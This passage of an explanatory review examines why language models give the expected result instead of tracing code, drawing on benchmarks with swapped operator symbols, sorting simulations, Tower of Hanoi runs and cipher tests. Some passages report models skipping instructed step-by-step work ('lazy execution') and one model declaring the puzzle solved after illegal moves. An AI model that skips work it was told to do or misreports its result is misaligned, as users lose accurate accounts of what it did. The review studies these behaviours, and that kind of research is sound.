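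The researchers also swapped multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The following line is from a program where a is 8, b is 2 and c is 3.

```c
ans = ((a + b) * c);
```

| Step | Ordinary meaning | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a and b | (8 + 2) * c | (8 + 2) * c |
| Apply the rule for + | 10 * c | 6 * c |
| Look up c | 10 * 3 | 6 * 3 |
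| Apply the rule for * | 30 | 2 |

The correct answer under the swapped rules is 2. An answer of 30 is the expected-outcome error, because the line would give 30 in almost any other language. A model could also apply the new rule to one symbol and the ordinary rule to the other. That gives 18 if it subtracts and then multiplies, or 3 if it adds and then divides, since the language drops the remainder.

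In a separate condition, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which few people or models encounter. These letters have no ordinary meaning for a model, so it must look each one up in the rules.

The table shows how often models predicted every final value correctly on 162 short programs with a median length of 19 lines. The researchers adapted the programs by hand from existing solutions and gave the variables random names, so the names offered no help.

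| Model | Ordinary symbols | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering at once | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain of thought | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 65% | 3% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

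As with tests built from correct programs, the scores with ordinary symbols don't measure whether a model used the supplied rules. QwQ-32B scored 93% with no rules in the prompt.

The same model scored 7% when the symbols were swapped, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only one point. A model from 2025 could therefore ignore the usual meaning of a plus sign, at least in a short program.

### What a fall in accuracy proves

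Models can generally understand a formal rule when they have to look at it, so an inability to read the rules probably doesn't explain why they do badly with swapped symbols. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in which models matched rules with descriptions in plain English. Most models scored close to 100%, including on the swapped rules. The weakest two, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, scored 80% to 90% on one version of the test.

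DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 18 points when the language used new symbols and 92 when it used swapped ones. Any change to a language makes it harder to use, but the new symbols replaced more of the language, including the words for if and while, which the swap left alone. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't easily explain the extra 74 points lost with swapped symbols, whereas a tendency to read symbols with their ordinary meanings easily would.

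Models split some of the rare letters into several tokens, which makes the prompt longer and could have hurt accuracy. Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that are each a single token. Without a chain of thought, the model's accuracy fell from 8.4% with the rare letters to 7.0% with the new symbols, so long prompts were not the main problem.

It also matters whether the swap changed how long the programs ran. If the text of a program stayed the same, exchanging "less than" with "greater than" could make a loop stop at once or run forever. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers rewrote the programs to match the new rules, but its prompt template and its description of how the benchmark was built suggest that they did. If so, a program that added two numbers would still add them, but with a minus sign, and the model had to do the same calculations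 in all three conditions with only the symbols changed.

The template also contains a worked example in which a program adds 10 and 23 to get 33, with a blank for the addition symbol. In the swapped language, the example would show 10 - 23 giving 33, so models would have read the unusual rule and also seen it applied.

A chain of thought raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 25% to 77% with ordinary symbols and from 12% to 48% with new ones, but with swapped symbols its accuracy fell from 5% to 2%. The chain of thought made the model much better at tracing programs, but if it still read the swapped symbols with their ordinary meanings, better tracing would only make it reach the wrong result more reliably.

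One would expect that pattern from wishful thinking, but it doesn't prove that the models ignored the new rules completely. A prediction counted as correct only if every variable had the right final value, so a single mistake could make it wrong. Suppose a model applied the new meaning correctly 90% of the time and a program used 20 swapped symbols during its run. If the mistakes were independent, the model would have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of making none. A model that followed the new rules most of the time could therefore still score near zero.

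Here too, counting how many wrong answers match the result under the ordinary rules would show whether a model ignored the changed rules or only lapsed now and then. In the worked line, ignoring them would give 30, while occasional lapses would sometimes give 18 or 3.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote the rules in the notation of the K framework, a system for defining programming languages that needs fewer and larger steps. With these rules, QwQ-32B scored 71% on the swapped symbols instead of 7%, but o3-mini scored 41% instead of 63%. The programs and the swap were the same, so whether these models applied the new meanings depended partly on how the prompt presented them, and a single low score is weak evidence of what a model can do.

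Even strong models failed again when the programs became large. These programs were generated automatically, with a median length of 794 lines and many nested loops and conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% on them with ordinary symbols, 47% with new ones and 39% with swapped ones. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 23% and 17%. Most of the loss now appeared with new symbols too, so it came more from the difficulty of continuing to apply unfamiliar rules than from the symbols' ordinary meanings.

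Models had less trouble naming the rules that a run would use than predicting its final values. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to name the rules, it scored 80% with ordinary symbols and 81% with swapped ones. When it predicted values, the swap lowered its score by 21 points. Asking for the rules may have forced the model to consult them. That question may also be easier to answer without understanding the rules, because a model can search for the rule that contains a plus sign without calculating with it.

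### Judging whether a program runs

PLSemanticsBench requires many steps in each answer, so low scores might reflect the number of steps more than a failure to use the rules. Marinov and colleagues therefore designed a task with a much shorter answer. Models received the same language and rules, but only had to say whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule described the error.

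The researchers took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each. One had a `break` outside a loop, and another had a `continue` outside a loop. The other three divided by zero, took a remainder after division by zero, or used an undeclared variable. With the originals, this gave 2,946 programs, a sixth of them valid. The researchers tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, such as Qwen2.5-Coder and Ministral 3. The study appeared in October 2026 but doesn't cover the leading models of that time.

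The table gives the results for the three best models on the short programs, with rules in the step-by-step notation shown above.

| Model | Ordinary symbols | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B, chain of thought | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, chain of thought | 97% | 78% | 68% |

This task gives a model credit even if it ignores the swap, because only one of the five errors, division by zero, involves a symbol whose meaning changed. The break and continue commands, the remainder sign and variable declarations all kept their ordinary meanings. The models' much higher scores here than in PLSemanticsBench therefore don't necessarily show that they handled the swap better. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, for example, scored 71% here and only 3% when it had to predict final values.

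A model that read every symbol in the usual way could therefore still be right about the valid programs and four of the five kinds of faulty program, which make up five sixths of the total, or about 83%. The best models scored between 71% and 81% with swapped symbols across both kinds of notation, which is no better than expected from models that ignored the swap.

Division by zero shows why. One of the faulty programs contains this line.

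```c
a = (3045 / 0);
```

Marinov and colleagues rewrote programs to match the swapped rules, so the same line would become this.

```c
a = (3045 * 0);
```

The supplied rules make the star mean division, so the line divides 3045 by zero and the program stops with an error. With the star's usual meaning, the line would multiply the two numbers without an error. A model that answers that the program runs has given the outcome expected from the usual meaning.

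Two of the study's results fit this account. Models became worse at spotting division by zero when the symbols changed places. When the three best models misjudged short programs, they had usually accepted a faulty program as valid. Each gave between 661 and 1,028 wrong answers over all conditions, including 509 to 779 of this kind. But those totals also cover ordinary and new symbols and may include simple oversights, so they don't show how much of this tendency came from the old meanings.

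Some of the other failures were arbitrary slips. Given a five-line program that took a remainder after division by zero, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified the error but gave the number of the rule listed after the correct one, so its answer was marked wrong. Each top model named the wrong rule in between 63 and 169 of its wrong answers.

Models lost more points with new symbols than with swapped ones in this study, the reverse of the result in PLSemanticsBench. Over all models and both notations, the median loss on short programs was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped ones. The difference between the tasks can explain the reversal. To notice a break command outside a loop, a model must know which symbol means "break", and the new symbols hid that while the swap did not. With new symbols, the models did lose more on errors involving break and continue than on other errors.

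Marinov and colleagues take both losses as evidence that models rely on what they learned in training and don't apply the supplied rules systematically. The loss with new symbols supports only the claim that models don't apply the rules systematically. A star-shaped character has no ordinary meaning in a programming language that has never used it, so the mistakes there must have another cause. The failures on division by zero are much better evidence that old meanings interfered.

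Larger models are sometimes worse than smaller ones at setting aside what they have learned. Xu, Yin and colleagues found this in *Code over Words*, which tested models in a setting where written rules determine the laws of the world and can change, so that lava might become safe. They attribute the result to the rules being written in natural language. Formal notation doesn't fully solve the problem, though, since PLSemanticsBench used it throughout and most of the models tested still failed on the swapped symbols. In *CodeCrash*, by contrast, larger models in most families lost less accuracy than smaller ones when the wording was altered.

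## Long runs: when models stop tracing and state a result

Strong models scored lower on the longest programs in PLSemanticsBench, even with ordinary symbols. One likely reason is that a single mistake can spoil the result of a whole run. If a model gets each step wrong independently with probability d and never corrects its mistakes, it gets all k steps right with probability (1 − d)^k.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
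|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model can avoid this risk by not tracing the run. The function below adds the even numbers less than n and subtracts the odd ones, as does a function in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024).

```python
def g(n):
    result = 0
    for k in range(n):
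        if k % 2 == 0:
            result = result + k
        else:
            result = result - k
    return result
```

For n = 100, the function returns −50. A model that traced all 100 passes with a 1% chance of error on each would get this right 37% of the time. A model could instead pair each even number with the odd number after it. Each pair contributes −1, so the 50 pairs give −50. Or it could treat the loop as the familiar one that adds all the numbers from 0 to 99, and answer 4,950.

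That last answer is an expected-outcome error, and producing it takes no more work for a million passes than for ten. Skipping steps is valid when the shortcut follows from the code as written, as the pairing shortcut does.

### Printing the sorted list

La Malfa and colleagues also asked models to simulate eight sorting routines, such as insertion sort and heapsort. Each routine had one version that used loops and one that called itself. The lists contained 10, 20, 30 or 40 random whole numbers between 0 and 100, and the models wrote a chain of thought.

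If a model traced these routines, its accuracy should fall steeply as the lists grew. A plain bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, takes 45 comparisons for 10 numbers and 780 for 40. With a 1% error rate per comparison, a model would get all 45 right 64% of the time, and all 780 about once in 2,500 attempts.

GPT-3.5's accuracy, by contrast, had little to do with the length of the list. It did well on lists of 40 numbers, where it wrote far fewer tokens than on shorter lists. It had stopped simulating the routine and printed the numbers in order, which La Malfa and colleagues call "lazy execution".

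Familiarity seemed to matter more than the number of steps. Models were most accurate on standard routines such as insertion sort and quicksort. With less common routines, they traced the steps they expected but failed even on short lists. However, the comparison between routines is not entirely reliable, because in the published code the recursive versions of insertion sort and selection sort are the same program, as are the loop versions of bubble sort and selection sort.

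The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old, dating from 2023. It is also unclear how far lazy execution extended beyond GPT-3.5. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, reports the same trends for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B in its main text, but a figure caption states that GPT-4 simulated the routines and did not execute lazily.

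All eight routines sort correctly, so lazy execution improved GPT-3.5's score. Answering from expectation can raise scores on any test built from correct programs. A sample prompt in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) has the same weakness. It tells the model to execute a five-step procedure exactly, without optimising it. With inputs of 5 and 8, the steps give 13, 104, 13, 5 and finally 40. But the procedure is equivalent to multiplying the two inputs, so a model that skipped the steps and calculated 5 × 8 would also answer 40.

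Sometimes the answer does contain a clue that a model skipped the steps. Long lists with repeated numbers often led GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to wrong results, even with bubble sort. One list of 30 numbers contained 58 four times, but the model's sorted list contained it only three times. Bubble sort can't lose a number, because it only swaps neighbours. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model left out the fourth 58 because another 58 in a row was too improbable. The result looks sorted, but a working sort would not have returned it, so it is a slip and not an expected-outcome error.

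### Familiar routines with a small change

To find out when shortcuts become harmful, La Malfa and colleagues paired five well-known algorithms with slightly altered versions. One altered version does the same as the function g above, another sorts a list in descending instead of ascending order, and a third tests whether the number after its input is prime. The altered versions were about as long as the originals and needed about as many steps. All the functions had uninformative names.

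GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did well on the originals and much worse on the altered versions. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues had found a similar drop with functions that kept their names. Here the names gave no help, so the familiar form of the code was probably enough to mislead the models. La Malfa and colleagues didn't report how many wrong answers matched the original algorithm's output. But they found that when GPT-3.5 had to complete code for a less familiar number sequence, its third most likely continuation belonged to the Fibonacci sequence.

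In other cases GPT-4's shortcuts worked. On programs with loops nested more than two deep, it wrote fewer tokens than Llama 3 70B and was more accurate. La Malfa and colleagues think it recognised patterns in the loops and guessed the result. Telling GPT-4 to simulate every instruction, using a prompt called Chain of Simulation, lowered its accuracy on these programs.

On simpler code, without loops, GPT-4 did better when it wrote out its steps. La Malfa and colleagues estimate that in more than 95% of its errors on this code, it had given only the final result. This doesn't prove that leaving out the steps caused the errors, because a model may be more likely to leave them out on difficult programs.

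### Long runs on the models of 2026

Chen and colleagues published a more current benchmark in October 2026. It has 400 cases, each with a program, a short-running input and a long-running one. Without tools, models predicted the output for both inputs, then the values of selected variables at two points during the long run, one inside a loop and one just after it.

In one case, a program reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few counts after each character. The short input has 5 characters. The long one has 1,002, and its correct output is 251,502. For the check inside the loop, a model had to give three values after 501 passes.

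The table shows the percentage of completed answers that were correct in each of the seven settings. The settings cover four model families, three of which Chen and colleagues tested with reasoning both high and off. For gpt-5.6-sol, "off" was the provider's minimum reasoning level.

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
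|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| gpt-5.6-sol, minimum | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| glm-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| qwen3.8-27b, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| qwen3.8-27b, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

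Over all four tasks, high reasoning added between 33.1 points (qwen3.8-27b) and 55.2 points (deepseek-v4-pro). But even the best setting gave wrong outputs for almost a quarter of the long runs. On the Python programs in the four high-reasoning settings, switching from the short input to the long one turned 339 right answers wrong and only 26 wrong answers right.

Without reasoning, qwen3.8-27b's results look more like those of a model that doesn't trace. Its accuracy was about the same on short and long runs, and it never predicted the values at either point in the loop correctly. It may have guessed some outputs from what the programs were for. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that a final output can be a single number or word, while the tasks inside and after the loop usually required several values, all of which had to be right.

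Chen and colleagues did not sort the wrong answers into expected outcomes and slips. But lazy execution requires an expected result that is easy to produce, and many of these programs don't have one. Anyone who knows that a routine sorts a list can write down the sorted list, but someone who knows what the string program counts still can't tell from that alone that the answer is 251,502.

We can't attribute the whole drop to the number of steps, because a longer input can also send the program down different branches and lead to larger numbers and longer answers. When Chen and colleagues compared different Python programs within the same task, doubling the length of the run raised the odds of a wrong answer by an estimated 5%, and the data were also consistent with no effect. Under the formula for independent mistakes, doubling the run would square the chance of success. A model that was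 right 77% of the time would then be right 59% of the time, and its odds of an error would more than double. Models may do better than that by taking shortcuts, but programs also differ in how hard their individual steps are.

Some programs were too hard for almost all the models. Chen and colleagues tested one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, on 30 inputs. The best setting got 6 of the 120 answers right, and the other six settings got none.

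### Having the algorithm and still failing

Models can fail at long procedures even when they don't have to work out the steps. The best-known evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving a stack of n disks to another peg takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

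In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to write out the full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and checked each list with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and soon reached zero.

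The Apple researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with shorter solutions.

Near the point of collapse, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, even though most were well within their token limits. GPT-3.5 had similarly written less when the lists became long, but it could skip the steps and still print the sorted list. In this puzzle, a model can't answer without writing the steps, because the answer consists of them.

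The paper drew several replies. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that models had deliberately cut long answers short. In another person's replication, one model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen also noted that the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models were highly accurate, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

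Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the largest Hanoi ones from a revised version, but kept their main conclusion. They replied that with 8 disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. By Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, the complete list would take about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens the models could write. A decision to stop early also wouldn't explain an illegal move, because the moves before the cut would still be legal.

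The two sides disagree about whether these failures show that models can't reason, but their results are both compatible with the narrower claim that a model may be able to write a correct program for a procedure and still be unable to carry it out move by move. The errors also don't fit a constant rate per step, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

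Announcing success after an illegal move can be an expected-outcome error, though the illegal move itself is not. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B tried to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 7 disks, which needs 127 moves. At move 23 it put a disk on top of a smaller one. It kept writing invalid moves until move 63, when it declared that all the disks were on the final peg. A correct solution would have put them there, but the moves it had written did not.

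In the other failures, the model may have chosen the wrong move or lost track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) separates the two causes by giving the model the best strategy and having it write the position of every piece after each move.

It is also unclear whether giving newer models a shortcut helps them. Chen and colleagues chose 12 difficult programs and gave gpt-5.6-sol a checked fact about each, such as a rule for how the values change from one pass to the next. With high reasoning, the model's score rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 when it gave only the output, and stayed at 24 when it also explained its reasoning. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

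### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the Hanoi failures were failures of execution, in which the models knew what to do but could not keep doing it correctly. The paper introduces a task that needs no planning. A model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total.

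A running total of random numbers has no usual value, which makes it a useful comparison with the sorting experiments. If the model gets the total wrong, it isn't because it fell back on an expected result.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without a chain of thought, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen to about 50% until turn 69.

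The models' accuracy fell over successive turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just old mistakes being carried forward. To find out why it happened, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories whose error rate they controlled. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. They call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which after many wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

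Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their chains of thought didn't refer back to those answers.

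Reasoning also allowed models to handle many more steps at once. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 with reasoning added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If mistakes are independent, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is a favourable case, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, while most programs need the result of one step before they can start the next.

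### Right working, wrong final answer

A model can also complete every step correctly and then report the wrong value. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "procedural hallucination". In its clearest example, a model was asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". When its written working was short, the model counted the letters correctly and gave the correct answer, 3. With longer working, it still counted correctly but answered 6 or 8. The 6 was the number of r's in all of the working, and the 8 came from a recent part of it.

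Most of their experiments tested recall, not calculation. A prompt might give KEY1 as "apple", continue with several hundred tokens of filler, give KEY2 as "banana", and end with a question about KEY1. In one test with 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly only 20% of the time. Karim and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the correct word. When the model had answered with the wrong word, the probe found the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing, which showed that the information was still present inside the model even though it had not determined the answer.

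Repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised the same model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. This shows that the model could answer when the value was nearby. Karim and colleagues don't report what happened when they repeated a wrong value instead, so the result doesn't fully separate the effect of distance from the effect of repetition. The main experiments used models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and it is unclear how often much larger models make this mistake.

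GPT-4's error on the faulty sort_even function looks similar, because it also described the code correctly before giving a wrong output, but the wrong value may have had a different source. In the strawberry example, it was another count from the working. GPT-4's answer here, [1, 2, 3], was what a correct sort_even would return, but it was also the input list, so GPT-4 could have copied it. Testing an input such as [3, 2, 1] would help separate the two explanations, because a correct function would return [1, 2, 3] and copying would give [3, 2, 1].

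## Why training favours the expected result

There are four main explanations for why language models overlook bugs, even though nobody intends to train them to. The text they learn from mostly describes procedures that work. Guessing the usual result can be more accurate than tracing each step. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. People also often want a reader to work out what they meant despite their mistakes. All four explanations could be true at once.

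### What the training text leaves out

A file containing the function `average` shows its name and its loop, but not that `total` was 2 after the first pass. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code model from Meta, argues that ordinary training treats code like any other text and so teaches what it looks like more than what it does. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code and documents models mostly learn from only imply how a program behaves when it runs. Meta's researchers tried to fill this gap by recording the variables, line by line, in runs of more than 120 million Python functions. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), Meta's model was the first with openly available weights to learn from such traces on a large scale between pre-training and post-training, so this kind of data is recent.

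Tutorials and textbooks do print results, but mostly for examples that work. It is hard to say how large this imbalance is for code, but there are figures for science. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported a positive result, against 44% of 71 papers whose publication didn't depend on the outcome. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a "null result gap": the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up when someone repeats the work. In its example, the shares are 92% and 36%, so the gap is 56 percentage points. Mathematics has a similar gap. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) quotes two mathematicians who worked with GPT-5 Pro and found that models put too much confidence in existing methods. This didn't surprise them, because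 the literature rarely discusses why an obvious strategy fails.

The forum post *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* argues that a model asked for the result of an expensive experiment that nobody has run may predict what people would have written if they had made the result up, which could differ from what would happen. Since most published experiments succeed, the made-up result would probably be a success too. Lee proposes testing for this bias by giving models the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking them to estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects the estimates to be too high for the trials that failed, but has not run the test.

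*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested whether models could predict the size of effects from the plans of economics studies. The studies' results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 predictions for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Three recent models overstated the differences between effects only slightly. When a forecast was 0.10 standard deviations higher, the reported effect was on average about 0.09 higher.

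These forecasts are too accurate to be merely plausible fiction, so a strong version of the forum argument fails for these studies. But Vivalt compared the forecasts with the results reported in the papers. When researchers report their results honestly, predicting the text of a paper and predicting the outcome are the same task.

The difference may be clearer in the details. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared simulated participants with real ones. Attitudes and behaviour were only weakly related in real people but more strongly related in the simulated data, possibly because people in written accounts usually act in line with their opinions. The errors in the estimated effects also varied widely between interventions, and some estimates were in the wrong direction.

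Post-training changes how optimistic models are, so the training text can't be the whole explanation. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models leaned towards positive outcomes when they estimated probabilities, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet leaned towards negative ones. Post-training reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models. Models also don't seem to favour their own projects. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), models predicted how well ideas for improving small machine-learning systems would work, and they were barely more optimistic about ideas they had written themselves. Predictions from the best model, Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in results.

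### When a guess beats tracing

Suppose that 95% of programs do what their names suggest, and that a model can work out the expected result from the name alone. A model that always gives that result is right 95% of the time. A model that traces each program, with a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, is right 95.1% of the time for five-step programs and 94.1% for six-step programs, so guessing from the name is more accurate for programs with six or more steps.

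More generally, let p be the share of programs that work and d the chance of a mistake at each step. Using the earlier formula for accumulated error, tracing and guessing are equally accurate when a run has this many steps:

```
k = ln(p) / ln(1 - d)
```

The table gives the longest run, in steps, on which tracing is at least as accurate as guessing.

| Share of programs that work | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step | 0.01% error per step |
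|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22 | 223 | 2,231 |
| 95% | 5 | 51 | 512 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Training that rewards accuracy on such a mix would therefore teach a model to guess the expected result on the longer runs. The model would score 95% overall but be wrong about every faulty program.

A model could also trace a program and then check the result against what it expected. If it traces 1,000 programs of 20 steps each, 50 of them faulty, with a 1% chance of error at each step, it will get the right result for about 818. The traced result will differ from the expected one in about 223 cases: 173 where the program works but the trace contains a mistake, 41 where the trace correctly shows a bug, and 9 where both the program and the trace are wrong. A model that gives the expected result whenever the two differ will get 950 programs right instead of 818, but it will miss all 41 bugs it had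 traced correctly. GPT-4's mistake on sort_even, which came after a correct description of the code, would fit this habit.

Pre-training can also lead to this behaviour. If a process gives the expected result 95% of the time, a well-calibrated model will assign that result a probability of 95%. But if the model always writes the most likely answer, it will report the expected result 100% of the time.

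These figures are illustrative. They assume that mistakes are independent and never cancel out, and that a wrong trace never happens to produce the expected result. Many programs also have names that don't determine their output, so a model couldn't guess the output from the name. The least realistic assumption is that faulty programs look just like working ones. A loop that starts at 1 instead of 0 is a visible warning, and a model that had learned to notice it could trace those programs carefully and guess the output of the rest.

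If the explanation is right, the errors should move to longer programs as models make fewer mistakes per step. The reasoning models of early 2025 rarely gave the original result for short, altered functions, while Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 still missed more violations in programs of over 100 lines. This fits the prediction but only weakly supports the explanation, because longer programs also cause more ordinary mistakes.

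Taherkhani and colleagues provide some evidence from real software. They gave models the files of 12 large Python projects and asked 480 questions about what happens when tests run. The median question involved nearly 4,000 executed lines. GPT-5.4 did best, with 37.7% correct. It got 81% of the questions about what stays true in every run. On questions about a single test, it got 48% of those about the values of variables and 7% of those about which assignment supplied each value. A general idea of what the code is for helps most with the first kind and least with the last. However, the last kind also required long lists in which every item had to be right.

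Some wrong answers described what the code could do instead of what it did. In one case the correct list had 44 links between assignments and uses, but the model gave 260 because it also followed helper functions that the question did not cover. In other cases models left out much of what ran, so the mistakes did not all point towards one expected answer.

### Measuring the pull of a likely answer

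Other researchers have measured this preference on tasks that have nothing to do with programs. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that models trained to continue text would do better when the correct answer was likely as text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. ("Autoregression" is another word for predicting the next token from the preceding ones.) Their argument starts from Bayes' rule:

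```
P(output | input)  ∝  P(input | output) × P(output)
```

The left side is the probability of an answer given the question. On the right, P(output) is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. If a task has only one correct answer and the model has learned the task perfectly, P(input | output) is zero for every other answer, so P(output) makes no difference. If the model is unsure of the task, several answers remain possible, and the ones that are more likely as text have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry it out.

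One test used a cipher called rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was not.

A low score on odd sentences could still come from arbitrary mistakes. To have a specific wrong answer to look for, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one. For example, they replaced "own" with "owl" in "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and GPT-4 decoded the word as "own". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the likelier word more often than the correct one. This is the same pattern as an expected-outcome error, although the task involves no program or bug.

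The less well a model knew a cipher, the further its answers strayed from the message. With a shift of 10, which is rare online, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous lines, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as the reverse. Ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending, so sorting backwards is not especially hard in itself.

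In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It did far better on rare tasks than earlier models had, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It scored about the same on common and rare versions of most tasks until the researchers made them harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the letter i, it again sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. The model dates from September 2024, so these figures don't describe current systems.

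*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) examines when a likely answer replaces the one the model worked out. GPT-4 decoded single words from a shift cipher letter by letter, then wrote the whole word. If it worked out S, T, A and Z, it should answer "STAZ", but "STAY" is a more likely word. The table shows the results for 100 common words and 100 nonsense words with a shift of 4.

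| GPT-4's written letters and final answer | Common words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| Letters right, answer right | 19 | 7 |
| Letters right, answer wrong | 7 | 14 |
| Letters wrong, answer right | 34 | 1 |
| Letters wrong, answer wrong | 40 | 78 |

When GPT-4 departed from its own working, it corrected its answers for 34 common words and introduced errors in 7. For nonsense words, it corrected 1 answer and introduced errors in 14. Ordinary text contains far more common words than nonsense, so a habit of departing from the working would usually help, as it did in the example with 1,000 programs.

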